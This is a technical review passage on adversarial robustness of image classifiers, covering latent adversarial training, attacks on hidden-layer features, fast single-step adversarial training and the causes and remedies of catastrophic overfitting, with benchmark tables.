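All these robustness figures come from FGSM attacks alone, and the size of those attacks is unclear. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa standardised their images by mean and standard deviation but did not state the units of the 0.1 radius. If it refers to standardised values, it corresponds to roughly 6/255 in pixel brightness, somewhat below the usual 8/255. If it refers to brightness between 0 and 1, it is about 26/255, which is very large.

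Later researchers did not consider a one-step test sufficient. Kumari and colleagues called the robustness gain of the stored-gradient method minor, noted that it had been shown only against the basic attack, and tested their own networks with up to 100 steps of PGD. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* used 50 steps from each of ten starting points, followed by AutoAttack to rule out gradient masking. Because 77.1% and 68.4% come from a one-step test, they are only upper bounds on robustness, and how far they exceed the true values is unknown. The figure for input training is more doubtful, because the test used the same attack as the training and FGSM training is prone to catastrophic overfitting. A multi-step attack could reverse the order of the two methods. The gains on clean images are the better-supported result of this period, because they do not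 depend on the choice of attack.

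## Weak hidden layers in robust image classifiers, 2019

By 2019, researchers who wanted a robust image classifier usually trained it on PGD adversarial examples, following Mądry and colleagues. This method trains the classifier to keep its final answer when the pixels change slightly, but it doesn't directly train the hidden layers to be robust. Kumari and colleagues split PGD-trained classifiers at successive hidden layers, attacked the features at each split, and found that the sub-networks were less robust than the whole classifiers. They then fine-tuned the classifiers against hidden-layer attacks, a method they named latent adversarial training (LAT). This raised accuracy under ordinary pixel attacks by four to seven percentage points on four of their five datasets.

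Most of that gain remained under a later, stronger test. The weakness of the sub-networks is harder to interpret, because it depends on how large a hidden perturbation can be and still count as small.

### Attacking one sub-network at a time

Let f now stand for the whole classifier, h for the layers up to the cut and g for the sub-network after it, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). For each cut, the measurement works as follows:

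1. Run PGD on the pixels of the test images, within the usual pixel radius.
2. For each image, compare the features at the cut before and after the attack, and record the largest change in any single feature.
3. Average these largest changes over the test set to get the hidden radius: ε = mean of ‖h(x) − h(x_adv)‖∞.
4. Return to the unaltered images, run PGD on their hidden features within that radius, and count how often g still gives the right label.

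In the first version of their paper, Kumari and colleagues state the radius rule as this equation. In the published version, they state that the radius is proportional to the average but do not give the constant.

The robust CIFAR-10 network used the architecture of Mądry and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was 87.25%, compared with 95.01% after ordinary training. In this network and the robust MNIST and CIFAR-100 networks, robustness generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers before the output scores.

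Unlike a fixed radius, the radius set by this rule grows with the features, so a network can't appear robust just by enlarging them. Networks enlarging their features in this way had been a problem in earlier hidden-layer training.

But the rule also lets every feature move as far as the one that moved most, and in a large layer this adds up. Suppose that a layer has 10,000 features, and that a pixel attack moves one of them by 1 and all the others by 0.1. The whole shift has an L2 norm of about 10. The hidden attack may move all 10,000 features by 1, which gives an L2 norm of 100. (The rule can also be too strict. Since the radius is an average, an image whose features shift more than usual has reachable states outside it.)

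### Equal radii give the opposite answer

In *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023) reported the seemingly opposite result that hidden layers resist attack better than the input, and that deeper layers resist best. They studied split computing, in which a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the hidden features to a server that runs the rest. Someone who intercepts the transmission can alter the features directly, so a weak hidden layer is dangerous in this setting even if no image could produce the altered features.

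The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifiers got right. The pixels and three hidden layers were attacked with the same numerical value of ε. The percentages are the share of pictures for which PGD changed the classifier's answer.

| Network | ε | Pixels | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
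| ResNet152 | 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152 | 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

The two papers used different networks, since Zhang and colleagues do not report any adversarial training, but the choice of radius matters more. In the two-feature network from the first section, an input attack of radius 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.3, while a hidden attack of the same radius lowers it by only 0.18, so the hidden layer looks stronger. Kumari and colleagues' rule sets the hidden radius at 0.3. With the same weights, the hidden attack then lowers the margin by 0.54, and the hidden layer looks weaker.

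Comparing the layers at equal radii is also arbitrary, because the features have no fixed scale. If the features were a tenth as large and the outgoing weights ten times as large, a hidden attack of radius 0.1 would lower the margin by 1.8, and the ranking of the layers would reverse.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that hidden layers are more robust. It rests on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let X be the image, Y its label and T the hidden features. They define distortion as the information about the label that gets lost between the image and the features, I(X;Y) − I(Y;T), and then compare an input attack and a hidden attack that cause equal distortion:

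I(X_adv;Y) − I(Y;T′) = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T_adv)

T′ stands for the features of the attacked image and T_adv for features attacked directly. An altered image cannot contain more information about the label than the original, so I(X_adv;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). It follows that I(Y;T′) ≤ I(Y;T_adv), meaning the directly attacked features keep at least as much information about the label as the features of the attacked image.

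The result follows almost directly from the definition, since the distortion of an input attack leaves out whatever the attack has already destroyed in the image. The experiments hold ε fixed, and the proof does not connect equal ε with equal distortion. On a small digit classifier with ε = 0.1, for instance, accuracy was 1.22% under the pixel attack and 20.58% under the hidden attack. Those numbers are useful to someone designing a split network whose features have a known scale. They do not contradict the 2019 measurement of how well a sub-network withstands shifts of the size that pixel attacks cause.

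### Can an image reach the weak states?

Since a hidden attack can succeed at states that no permitted image produces, some of the weakness that Kumari and colleagues measured may be harmless to a classifier whose attackers control only the pixels. In the same paper they proposed a pixel attack, the Latent Attack, that tests this fairly directly. It first finds a bad hidden state and then looks for an image that produces it:

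1. Run PGD on the hidden features at the chosen layer, within the hidden radius, to find a state h(x) + Δ that the sub-network misclassifies.
2. Hold that state fixed as a target. Change the pixels by small steps, within the pixel radius, so as to reduce the distance |h(x + μ) − (h(x) + Δ)|.
3. Start again from the altered image, with a new target, and repeat.

In the two-feature network, the first step gives the target (1.2, 1.8), where the margin is −0.14. The second step may change each input by at most 0.1. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the input that comes closest to the target is (0.9, 0.6), with hidden features (1.2, 1.5) and a margin of 0.1. The ordinary input attack reached the same input, and the classifier is still correct there. The network has a weak hidden layer but no adversarial example within the radius.

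The real networks behaved in much the same way. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 47.46% under the Latent Attack and 47.41% under ten steps of PGD. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. The Latent Attack had a visible advantage only on MNIST, where accuracy was 90.78%, compared with 92.52% under 100 steps of PGD. This suggests that the weak hidden states were not easy to reach through the pixels, since an attack aimed at them should otherwise have done far better than one that ignores them.

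The choice of layer supports the same conclusion. The attack worked best from the first hidden cut on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and from the second on CIFAR-10, even though the sub-networks were weaker at deeper cuts. Early features are only a few operations from the pixels, so an image can come close to matching target features there. This evidence is only suggestive, because a gradient search may also fail to find an image that exists.

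An earlier attack also steered hidden features by changing pixels, but chose its targets differently. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took the features of a second, real picture as the target. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) writes the problem as

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_t)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

where x is the source picture, x_t a picture of another class and x′ the altered source. Sabour and colleagues found that imperceptible changes could make the internal representation of one picture mimic that of another. When they turned the altered features back into an image, the result resembled the target picture.

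At least one image, x_t itself, is certain to produce Sabour's target, though it usually lies far outside the radius around x. The Latent Attack finds its target by searching feature space, so that target may not match any image. But the attack does not require a second image, and its target is close to the source's features.

Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019), in *AdvGAN++*, cited the weak hidden layers as their motive for another kind of attack. They trained a separate network, a generator, to turn a picture's hidden features into an adversarial version of the picture. An older generator, AdvGAN, started from the picture itself. They trained both generators against an undefended CIFAR-10 WideResNet, then tested the resulting images on a version of the same network trained with multi-step FGSM. The new generator's attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time, compared with 13.94% for AdvGAN's.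 Hidden features are evidently a good starting point for a generator. But the generator takes the features as input without perturbing them, so its success has little bearing on whether small hidden perturbations are dangerous.

In 2021, Yu, Gao and Xu tested robust classifiers more rigorously in *LAFEAT*. They froze the classifier under attack and trained a small extra classifier on the features of each intermediate block. Their attack then changed the pixels to mislead both an extra classifier and the original one. Defences that relied on misleading gradients at the output did much worse under LAFEAT than under PGD. Accuracy fell from 78.68% to 11.09% for one and from 77.68% to 0.21% for another.

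Hidden features hardly helped in attacks on soundly trained networks. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Yu and colleagues attacked, 12 had kept more than 43% accuracy under AutoAttack, which uses only the network's input and output. LAFEAT lowered those figures by only 0.10 to 0.22 percentage points, even with about twelve times as many passes through the network. For an attacker who can change only the pixels, hidden features are therefore mainly useful for getting around gradient masking.

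### Why strengthen the sub-network at all?

Kumari and colleagues justified their training method with a bound on Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. For the whole network it is the smallest number L_f for which

‖f(x + ν) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_f · ‖ν‖

holds for every ν. A change ν at the pixels becomes a change of at most L_h·‖ν‖ at the cut, and the sub-network stretches that by at most L_g. Therefore

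L_f ≤ L_g · L_h

If training lowers L_g without changing L_h, the upper bound on the network's sensitivity falls, so it is reasonable to train the sub-network.

This bound does not prove that the training will work, because the true L_f may be well below it. Measured in the max norm near the example point, the lower layers of the two-feature network have a constant of 3 and the sub-network has a constant of 1.8, which gives a bound of 5.4. The whole network's constant is only 3, because the input change that moves the hidden features most does not move both in the direction to which the sub-network is most sensitive. A network could therefore lower its bound from 5.4 to 4 while its true constant rose from 3 to 3.5. The bound would also stay the same if L_g halved while L_h doubled, as happens when a network merely enlarges its features.

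Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that a network can be robust even if its sub-networks are not. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants locally, by adding noise and recording the largest change in output relative to the change in input. The estimate for the whole network was lower after PGD training than after ordinary training, but the sub-networks showed no such pattern. These estimates are probably too low, because random noise seldom finds the direction that changes the output most.

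### Fine-tuning against two attacks

LAT starts from a network that has already gone through PGD training. It adds a hidden-layer attack at one chosen layer and continues for a few epochs, or passes through the training data. For each batch of images the algorithm does the following:

1. Run PGD on the pixels and compute the loss on the altered images. This is the input term.
2. Run the unaltered images up to the chosen layer, and set the hidden radius from the shift that the pixel attack causes there.
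3. Run PGD on the features of the unaltered images within that radius, and compute the loss of the sub-network on the result. This is the hidden term.
4. Add the two: loss = ω · (input term) + (1 − ω) · (hidden term), with ω = 0.2.
5. Take one training step on the combined loss.

With ω = 0.2, the hidden term has four times the weight of the input term. Step 2 repeats for every batch, so the radius adjusts as the scale of the features changes during training.

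On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose with ω and then levelled off, and beyond that point clean accuracy began to fall. Robust accuracy can't keep rising up to ω = 1, because the hidden term disappears at that value, leaving only ordinary adversarial training, which gave much lower robustness.

Kumari and colleagues ran two controls for the same number of epochs. One continued the PGD training, and the other followed the LAT algorithm but replaced the hidden attack with random Gaussian noise. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. The pixel radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. The short PGD attack took 10 steps on SVHN and both CIFAR datasets, 8 on Restricted ImageNet and 40 on MNIST.

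| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Short PGD | 100-step PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 47.12% | 46.19% | 87.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 46.99% | 46.41% | 87.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | LAT | 53.84% | 53.04% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training | 22.72% | 22.21% | 60.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 22.44% | 21.86% | 60.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | LAT | 27.03% | 26.41% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | PGD training | 54.58% | 53.52% | 91.88% |
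| SVHN | Random noise | 54.69% | 53.96% | 92.45% |
| SVHN | LAT | 60.23% | 59.97% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | PGD training | 17.52% | 16.04% | 91.83% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Random noise | 18.81% | 17.32% | 91.59% |
| Restricted ImageNet | LAT | 22.00% | 20.11% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | PGD training | 93.75% | 92.92% | 98.40% |
| MNIST | Random noise | 93.59% | 92.16% | 98.28% |
| MNIST | LAT | 94.21% | 93.31% | 98.38% |

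On CIFAR-10, two epochs of LAT raised accuracy under 100-step PGD by 6.85 points over continued PGD training, from 46.19% to 53.04%. The gain was 6.45 points on SVHN after one epoch, 4.20 on CIFAR-100 after five, and 4.07 on Restricted ImageNet after two. On MNIST, where the network was already robust, the gain was only 0.39 points.

Random noise had little effect. Its largest effect was a gain of 1.28 points on Restricted ImageNet, and it made results slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The noise version also brings unaltered images back into training, as LAT's hidden term does, so their return can't explain LAT's gains.

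Perturbing hidden layers improved clean accuracy only on the two CIFAR datasets, although earlier regularisation experiments had encouraged the hope that it would improve clean accuracy as well as robustness. Clean accuracy rose by about half a point on both, from 87.27% to 87.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.38% to 60.94% on CIFAR-100. It fell by 0.23 points on SVHN, by 0.02 on MNIST (two digits out of 10,000) and by 1.97 on Restricted ImageNet, where roughly one point of clean accuracy was lost for every two points of robustness gained.

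### Which layer, and which attack inside it

The LAT rows in the table come from the best layer for each dataset. Kumari and colleagues number the input as layer 0, and the best layer was 11 for CIFAR-10, 10 for SVHN, 7 for CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, and 2 for MNIST. Choosing the best of several layers by their final results inflates a method's measured gain somewhat, but a gain of six points is too large for this to be the main cause.

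A variant that chose at random among layers 5, 7, 9 and 11 at each training step supports that view. On CIFAR-10 it reached 53.50% robust accuracy and 87.31% clean accuracy. The robustness gain therefore didn't depend on knowing the right layer in advance, although the small gain in clean accuracy almost disappeared.

Depth did matter when the perturbed layer stayed fixed. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of training grew with the depth of that layer, then shrank near the output. The measured weakness of the sub-networks followed the same pattern, and Kumari and colleagues explained that training helps most where the sub-network is weakest. The match is good evidence that the measurement captures something useful for training, even though the same weakness was of little use in the Latent Attack.

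Training against hidden states that images seldom reach may help because resisting the hidden attack requires a wider margin. The two-feature classifier fails its hidden attack by 0.14. If training raised the margin at x from 0.4 to 0.6 without changing the sub-network's slopes, the classifier would pass the hidden attack by 0.06 and withstand an input attack of radius 0.19 instead of 0.13. It would improve in this way even though the hidden attack's worst state, (1.2, 1.8), is out of reach. Nobody has tested whether this happens in the large networks.

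The quality of the hidden attack mattered more than its norm. Replacing the max-norm PGD attack at layer 11 with an L2-norm PGD attack gave 53.46% robust accuracy and 88.02% clean accuracy, the highest clean accuracy of any variant. Replacing it with single-step FGSM gave only 48.83% robust accuracy and 87.26% clean accuracy. Kumari and colleagues considered this no improvement, though the robust accuracy is a point or two above that of continued PGD training. They do not state how many PGD steps they used to test the variants, so small differences between these figures mean little. They also do not explain why the single-step attack did so badly. A single step may miss the worst hidden states because the loss is curved within the hidden radius, or the network may learn to resist only that step.

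The researchers also checked that the gain did not come from gradient masking. They tested the networks with PGD at several pixel radii, two attacks that work without gradients, and one that transferred adversarial images from a separate robust network. The LAT network did better than the PGD-trained one in all these tests. After fine-tuning, most of its sub-networks were also more robust to attacks on hidden features.

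### The model under later attacks

A year later, Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 model with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 49.12%, down from the reported 53.04%. Accuracy was 51.80% and 49.15% under the two PGD variants, 49.54% under FAB and 58.20% under Square Attack. Square Attack was the weakest and the only one that does not use gradients, so the results show no sign of gradient masking. The drop of 3.92 points was not unusual, as the model of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.00 points.

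The continued-training control was not tested with AutoAttack, so the size of the LAT gain under that attack is uncertain. The nearest substitute is the model of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy, 87.14%. It kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. By that comparison, LAT improves accuracy by about five points, compared with seven under PGD.

The same results include a CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues had released in 2019 with a public software library. It was trained with ordinary PGD training, without perturbing hidden layers. Its clean accuracy was 87.03%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.25%, slightly higher than the LAT model's. The architecture and training settings differ, so this does not cancel LAT's gain over its own starting point. But changes to ordinary PGD training could evidently achieve as much, and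 the 2019 experiments do not show whether LAT would have improved the stronger network too.

Yu and colleagues cite the Latent Attack as an earlier attack on hidden features, but they did not include the LAT model among the 24 CIFAR networks they attacked with LAFEAT. If the LAT model behaves like the other soundly trained networks, LAFEAT would lower its accuracy by only a few tenths of a point more than AutoAttack does.

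Yu and colleagues tried a related way of making hidden layers robust. They trained two WideResNets on seven-step PGD images and gave one of them extra classifiers on its intermediate blocks, which were also trained to label the attacked images correctly. They perturbed only the pixels. The network with the extra classifiers had higher clean accuracy (83.53% versus 79.56%) but nearly the same accuracy under LAFEAT (41.26% versus 41.05%). Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that robust hidden features make the whole network more robust, but a difference of a fifth of a point between two networks is very weak evidence. LAT, which attacks the features directly, improved robustness far more and clean accuracy far less on the same dataset.

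Later work has also argued that PGD training neglects the hidden layers. *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (2023) argues that such training never exposes a network sufficiently to the perturbations of an intermediate-layer attack. To correct this, it adds a term to the loss that grows as an image's hidden features move away from the centre of their cluster. Like the extra classifiers, this term trains the intermediate layers without adding a perturbation to them.

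## Fast adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Latent adversarial training made a slow procedure slower by adding a second attack to every update. In 2019 and 2020, other researchers found several ways to train robust classifiers with much less computation, the simplest of which uses a single attack step per update. However, a network trained with single-step attacks can lose nearly all its robustness within one epoch, partway through a run that seems to be going well.

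### Counting passes

Most of the computation in training goes into passes, each of which runs a batch forward through the network and then backpropagates through it. Ordinary training needs one pass per weight update. FGSM training needs two, one to compute the pixel gradients for the attack and one on the altered images to compute the weight gradients. PGD training with K steps needs K + 1, so the usual seven-step version needs eight.

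Measured training times closely match this count. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that one epoch on CIFAR-10 took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, 25 seconds with a one-step attack and 13 seconds with a method that needs only one pass per update. The ratio of these times is almost exactly 8 to 2 to 1.

That one-pass method comes from Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. It takes the weight gradients and the pixel gradients from the same backward pass:

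1. Add the current perturbation δ to the batch and run one pass.
2. Move the weights one step downhill. Move δ by ε·sign(∇ₓL) and clip it to the radius.
3. Repeat both steps on the same batch, m times in all. Then load the next batch and start it with the δ left over from the last one.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training. However, every attack step uses slightly outdated weights, and the first update on each batch uses a perturbation made for other images. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa had accepted the same mismatch when they added stored gradients to hidden layers.

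With m = 8 repeats, free training brought a WideResNet to 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 in 785 minutes. Seven-step PGD training reached 45.8% in 5,418 minutes. Ordinary training took 780 minutes. Clean accuracy was 86.0% for the free method and 87.3% for PGD. Fewer repeats gave a weaker attack, and with m = 2, robust accuracy fell to 33.9% while clean accuracy rose to 91.5%. FreeLB, a later method for text classifiers, applies a variant of the idea to word embeddings.

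Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, kept several attack steps per update but reduced the computation that most of them needed. Pixels affect the loss only through the first layer's output, so by the chain rule the pixel gradient combines p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, with the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels. Computing p takes a full pass through the network, while computing the derivative involves only the first layer.

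Their algorithm, YOPO-m-n, computes p once, holds it fixed for n attack steps that run only the first layer, and repeats this m times. It adds up the weight gradients from the full passes and then updates the weights, so no pass goes to waste. YOPO-5-3 takes 15 attack steps for five full passes. (Free training is nearly the same as YOPO-m-1, except that it updates the weights after every pass.)

In the two-feature network from the first section, with the margin in place of the loss, p is (1, −0.8) everywhere because the sub-network is a single weighted sum. Steps that reuse p are therefore exact. In a deep network, p changes as the attack changes the image, so it must be recomputed. YOPO-3-5 takes 15 attack steps, like YOPO-5-3, but recomputes p only three times. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.0%, compared with 48.0% for YOPO-5-3. A latent attack on the first layer would use the same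 p to change that layer's output, but YOPO uses it only to change pixels.

YOPO-5-3 finished in 476 minutes, while ten-step PGD took 2,713 minutes and reached 47.0%. YOPO's low-compute steps explain less than half of that speedup. They cut the number of passes from eleven to five, which makes training 2.2 times faster, and training for 40 epochs instead of 105 makes it another 2.6 times faster. Zhang and colleagues argue that YOPO needs fewer epochs because every pass helps update the weights. Shafahi and colleagues answered that free training matched YOPO, with 48.0%, once they used the same architecture and batch size.

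### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak for training. They suspected that free training succeeded mainly because its attack starts from a perturbation other than zero. Their method draws each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, and then takes one step:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ)), −ε, ε )

With a perturbation radius of 8/255 and a step size α of 10/255, the network kept 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. When each training perturbation started at zero, accuracy under the same attack was 0.0%.

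To rule out gradient masking, the researchers also trained small MNIST networks and computed their robustness exactly, with an integer-programming solver instead of an attack. At radius 0.1, the solver verified robustness on 96.8% of test digits for random-start FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD training.

The paper became known for its training speed. It reports training a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD code on the same hardware. Most of this saving comes from a different network, a shorter schedule with a cyclic learning rate, and half-precision arithmetic. The same changes cut seven-step PGD to 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack accounts for a factor of less than three.

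### What happens in a training run

Wong and colleagues called the failure of the zero-start runs catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) recorded it at much finer time resolution, using plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. In one, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, and checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the drop took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

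An ordinary training log does not show the collapse. Over the 100 batches in which robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Because of gradient masking, the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, and even a weak iterative attack was misleading. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network.

A collapsed network can also fail against attacks smaller than the one it trained on. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) applied FGSM at different radii to a network trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255.

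Multi-step training has a milder problem called robust overfitting, in which test robustness peaks and then declines while robustness on the training images keeps improving. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) observed the peak at epoch 108 of 200 in a PGD-trained network. They attribute the decline to the network gradually ceasing to use features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. The decline takes dozens of epochs and does not bring robustness to zero.

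### Why one step can miss

A curve in one dimension is enough to show how a network can resist a one-step attack and fail against ten smaller steps. Let t be the distance moved along some direction, with radius 1, and let the margin be

m(t) = 0.5 − 4t + 4t²

At the clean image, t = 0, the margin is 0.5 and its slope is −4. Extrapolating in a straight line gives a margin of −3.5 at t = 1, so FGSM moves there. But the curve has risen again by then, and the actual margin is 0.5. The model classifies that point correctly, so training on it has no mistake to fix. PGD with steps of 0.25 stops at t = 0.5, where the margin is −0.5.

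A random start changes where the step ends. The third column of the table gives the share of attacks that end at a point the example classifier misclassifies. The last column gives the accuracy under PGD that Wong and colleagues measured for real CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same start and step size.

| Start | Step, in multiples of the radius | Attacks ending at a wrong answer | Measured PGD accuracy |
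|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0% | 0.0% |
| Random | 1 | 35% | 44.0% |
| Random | 1.25 | 30% | 46.1% |
| Random | 2 | 0% | 0.0% |

With a step of twice the radius, clipping moves every attack to the edge of the permitted region, which wastes the random start. The example is far too simple to show which of the two successful settings is better, but it agrees with Wong and colleagues' explanation that training examples need to cover the whole region, not only its corners.

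A random start makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that random-start FGSM and free training can also collapse. Stopping a run early preserves some robustness, but the models are worse than they need to be. Wong and colleagues had stopped a zero-start run early to keep it from collapsing, and the model reached 38.9% robust accuracy and only 71.1% clean accuracy.

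### The gradient-alignment penalty

FGSM relies on local linearity, the assumption that

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x)

holds throughout the permitted region. If it held exactly, the gradient would be the same at every point and FGSM would find the worst one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore train the network to keep its gradients aligned. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM loss:

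λ · average of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

Here η is a random point within the radius, cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a straight line. In the example, the slope at η is −4 + 8η, which has the same sign as the slope at zero for three quarters of the possible η. The cosine in one dimension is always 1 or −1, so 1 − cos is 0 for those η and 2 for the rest, and its average is 0.25 · 2 = 0.5.

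The penalty is slow to compute because it contains gradients, so lowering it requires differentiating through a gradient computation (double backpropagation). Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods with the same settings and timed them in *FastAT Benchmark*. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 94 minutes, compared with 33 for plain FGSM and 116 for PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, GradAlign took ten hours and PGD took eight, so the penalty added more time than FGSM saved.

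GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting in the experiments Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported, but it does not do so in every setting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three of its GradAlign runs at radius 16/255 collapsed and ended with no robustness to PGD. A different λ might have helped, but searching for it takes additional compute.

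Andriushchenko and Flammarion hoped that later methods would stabilise the gradients without double backpropagation. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* made one attempt in 2021, proposing to perturb the hidden layers in a single step. ELLE, a 2024 attempt, directly penalises departures from linearity. In Pan and Yao's three CIFAR-10 runs, ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. They take this spread as a sign of catastrophic overfitting.

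### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Curvature describes a collapsed network but doesn't explain how training produces one. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, points to abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the attack than before it. The example classifier would produce them if its curve rose a little more steeply, since the margin at t = 1 would then exceed 0.5. According to Lin, training on these examples further distorts the decision boundary, which then produces more of them. Suppressing them prevented the collapse in Lin's experiments.

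The remedy failed on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, where Teymourian and colleagues found that the network kept only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. They blame the fixed step size instead. A network trained only on perturbations of one magnitude can become robust to that magnitude but remain vulnerable to smaller ones, as in the curve above.

Their warning signal, PertAlign, is the cosine between the gradient used to build the attack and the gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes both gradients, so the signal adds almost no computation. In a plain FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged around batch 3,825. The GradAlign cosine gave the same warning but required more computation.

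SORA, their training method, uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Let v be the slope along the attack direction after a step, divided by the slope before it. If the loss is a parabola and the step had size α, the worst point lies at

α / (1 − v)

In the example, the slope goes from −4 at t = 0 to +4 at t = 1, so v = −1 and the formula gives 1/2, where the curve is lowest. SORA replaces α with a constant, averages v over past batches and caps the result at twice the radius. It then gives every pixel value its own random step between zero and that limit.

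On CIFAR-10 the limit stayed at its cap for almost the whole run, so it worked almost like a fixed limit. On PathMNIST it kept changing, and SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Without the adaptive limit, accuracy under ten-step PGD on that dataset fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a trojan. In their account, the FGSM perturbation comes to act as a trigger because it carries a faint pattern for the correct class, and the network classifies by that pattern instead of the picture. They tested this by penalising perturbations that resemble the running average perturbation for their class. With the penalty, random-start FGSM training at radius 16/255 ended with 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero.

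This is weaker evidence for triggers than it seems, because the penalty also makes the perturbations more varied, and both Wong and colleagues and Teymourian and colleagues would expect variety to help. Zhao and colleagues found that after a collapse the perturbations for different classes overlap almost completely, so any class pattern must be a small part of them.

They also found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers kept all three runs stable, but ordinary weight decay did not. Lin similarly describes "pseudo-robust shortcuts" through the network and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training.

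To study where the weights go during the collapse, Pan compared the current weights with their moving average over roughly the last 2,000 batches. The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD while the current one collapsed. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. No loss barrier separates the two states, and the collapsed one does not have a lower training loss.

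Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does not bring them back. The proposed remedy is a guard that resets the weights to their moving average if validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. The timing of the reset is critical. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of ten, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

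These studies agree that the one-step attack stops pointing in a harmful direction shortly before robustness disappears. Pan also measured this change, finding that the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. The studies disagree about the cause. Lin describes a feedback loop in which training pushes the network towards collapse, while Pan describes a random drift that training fails to correct.

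One of Pan's results suggests a push rather than random drift, at least for plain FGSM. The guard fails there because the drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too. Random drift is more plausible for methods that also penalise differences between the clean and attacked outputs, and Pan combines the guard with a method of this kind.

### Accuracy in 2026

Pan and Yao's benchmark compares methods fairly on CIFAR-10 by using a ResNet-18, a perturbation radius of 8/255 and no extra training data for each one. Pan's guarded method followed the same protocol.

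| Training method | Attack steps | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 1 | 37.3% | 33 min |
| Random-start FGSM | 1 | 43.1% | 32 min |
| Free | 1 per update | 44.3% | 33 min |
| Lin's penalty on abnormal examples | 1 | 47.4% | 31 min |
| GradAlign | 1 | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET | 1 | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 1 | 50.1% | 49 min |
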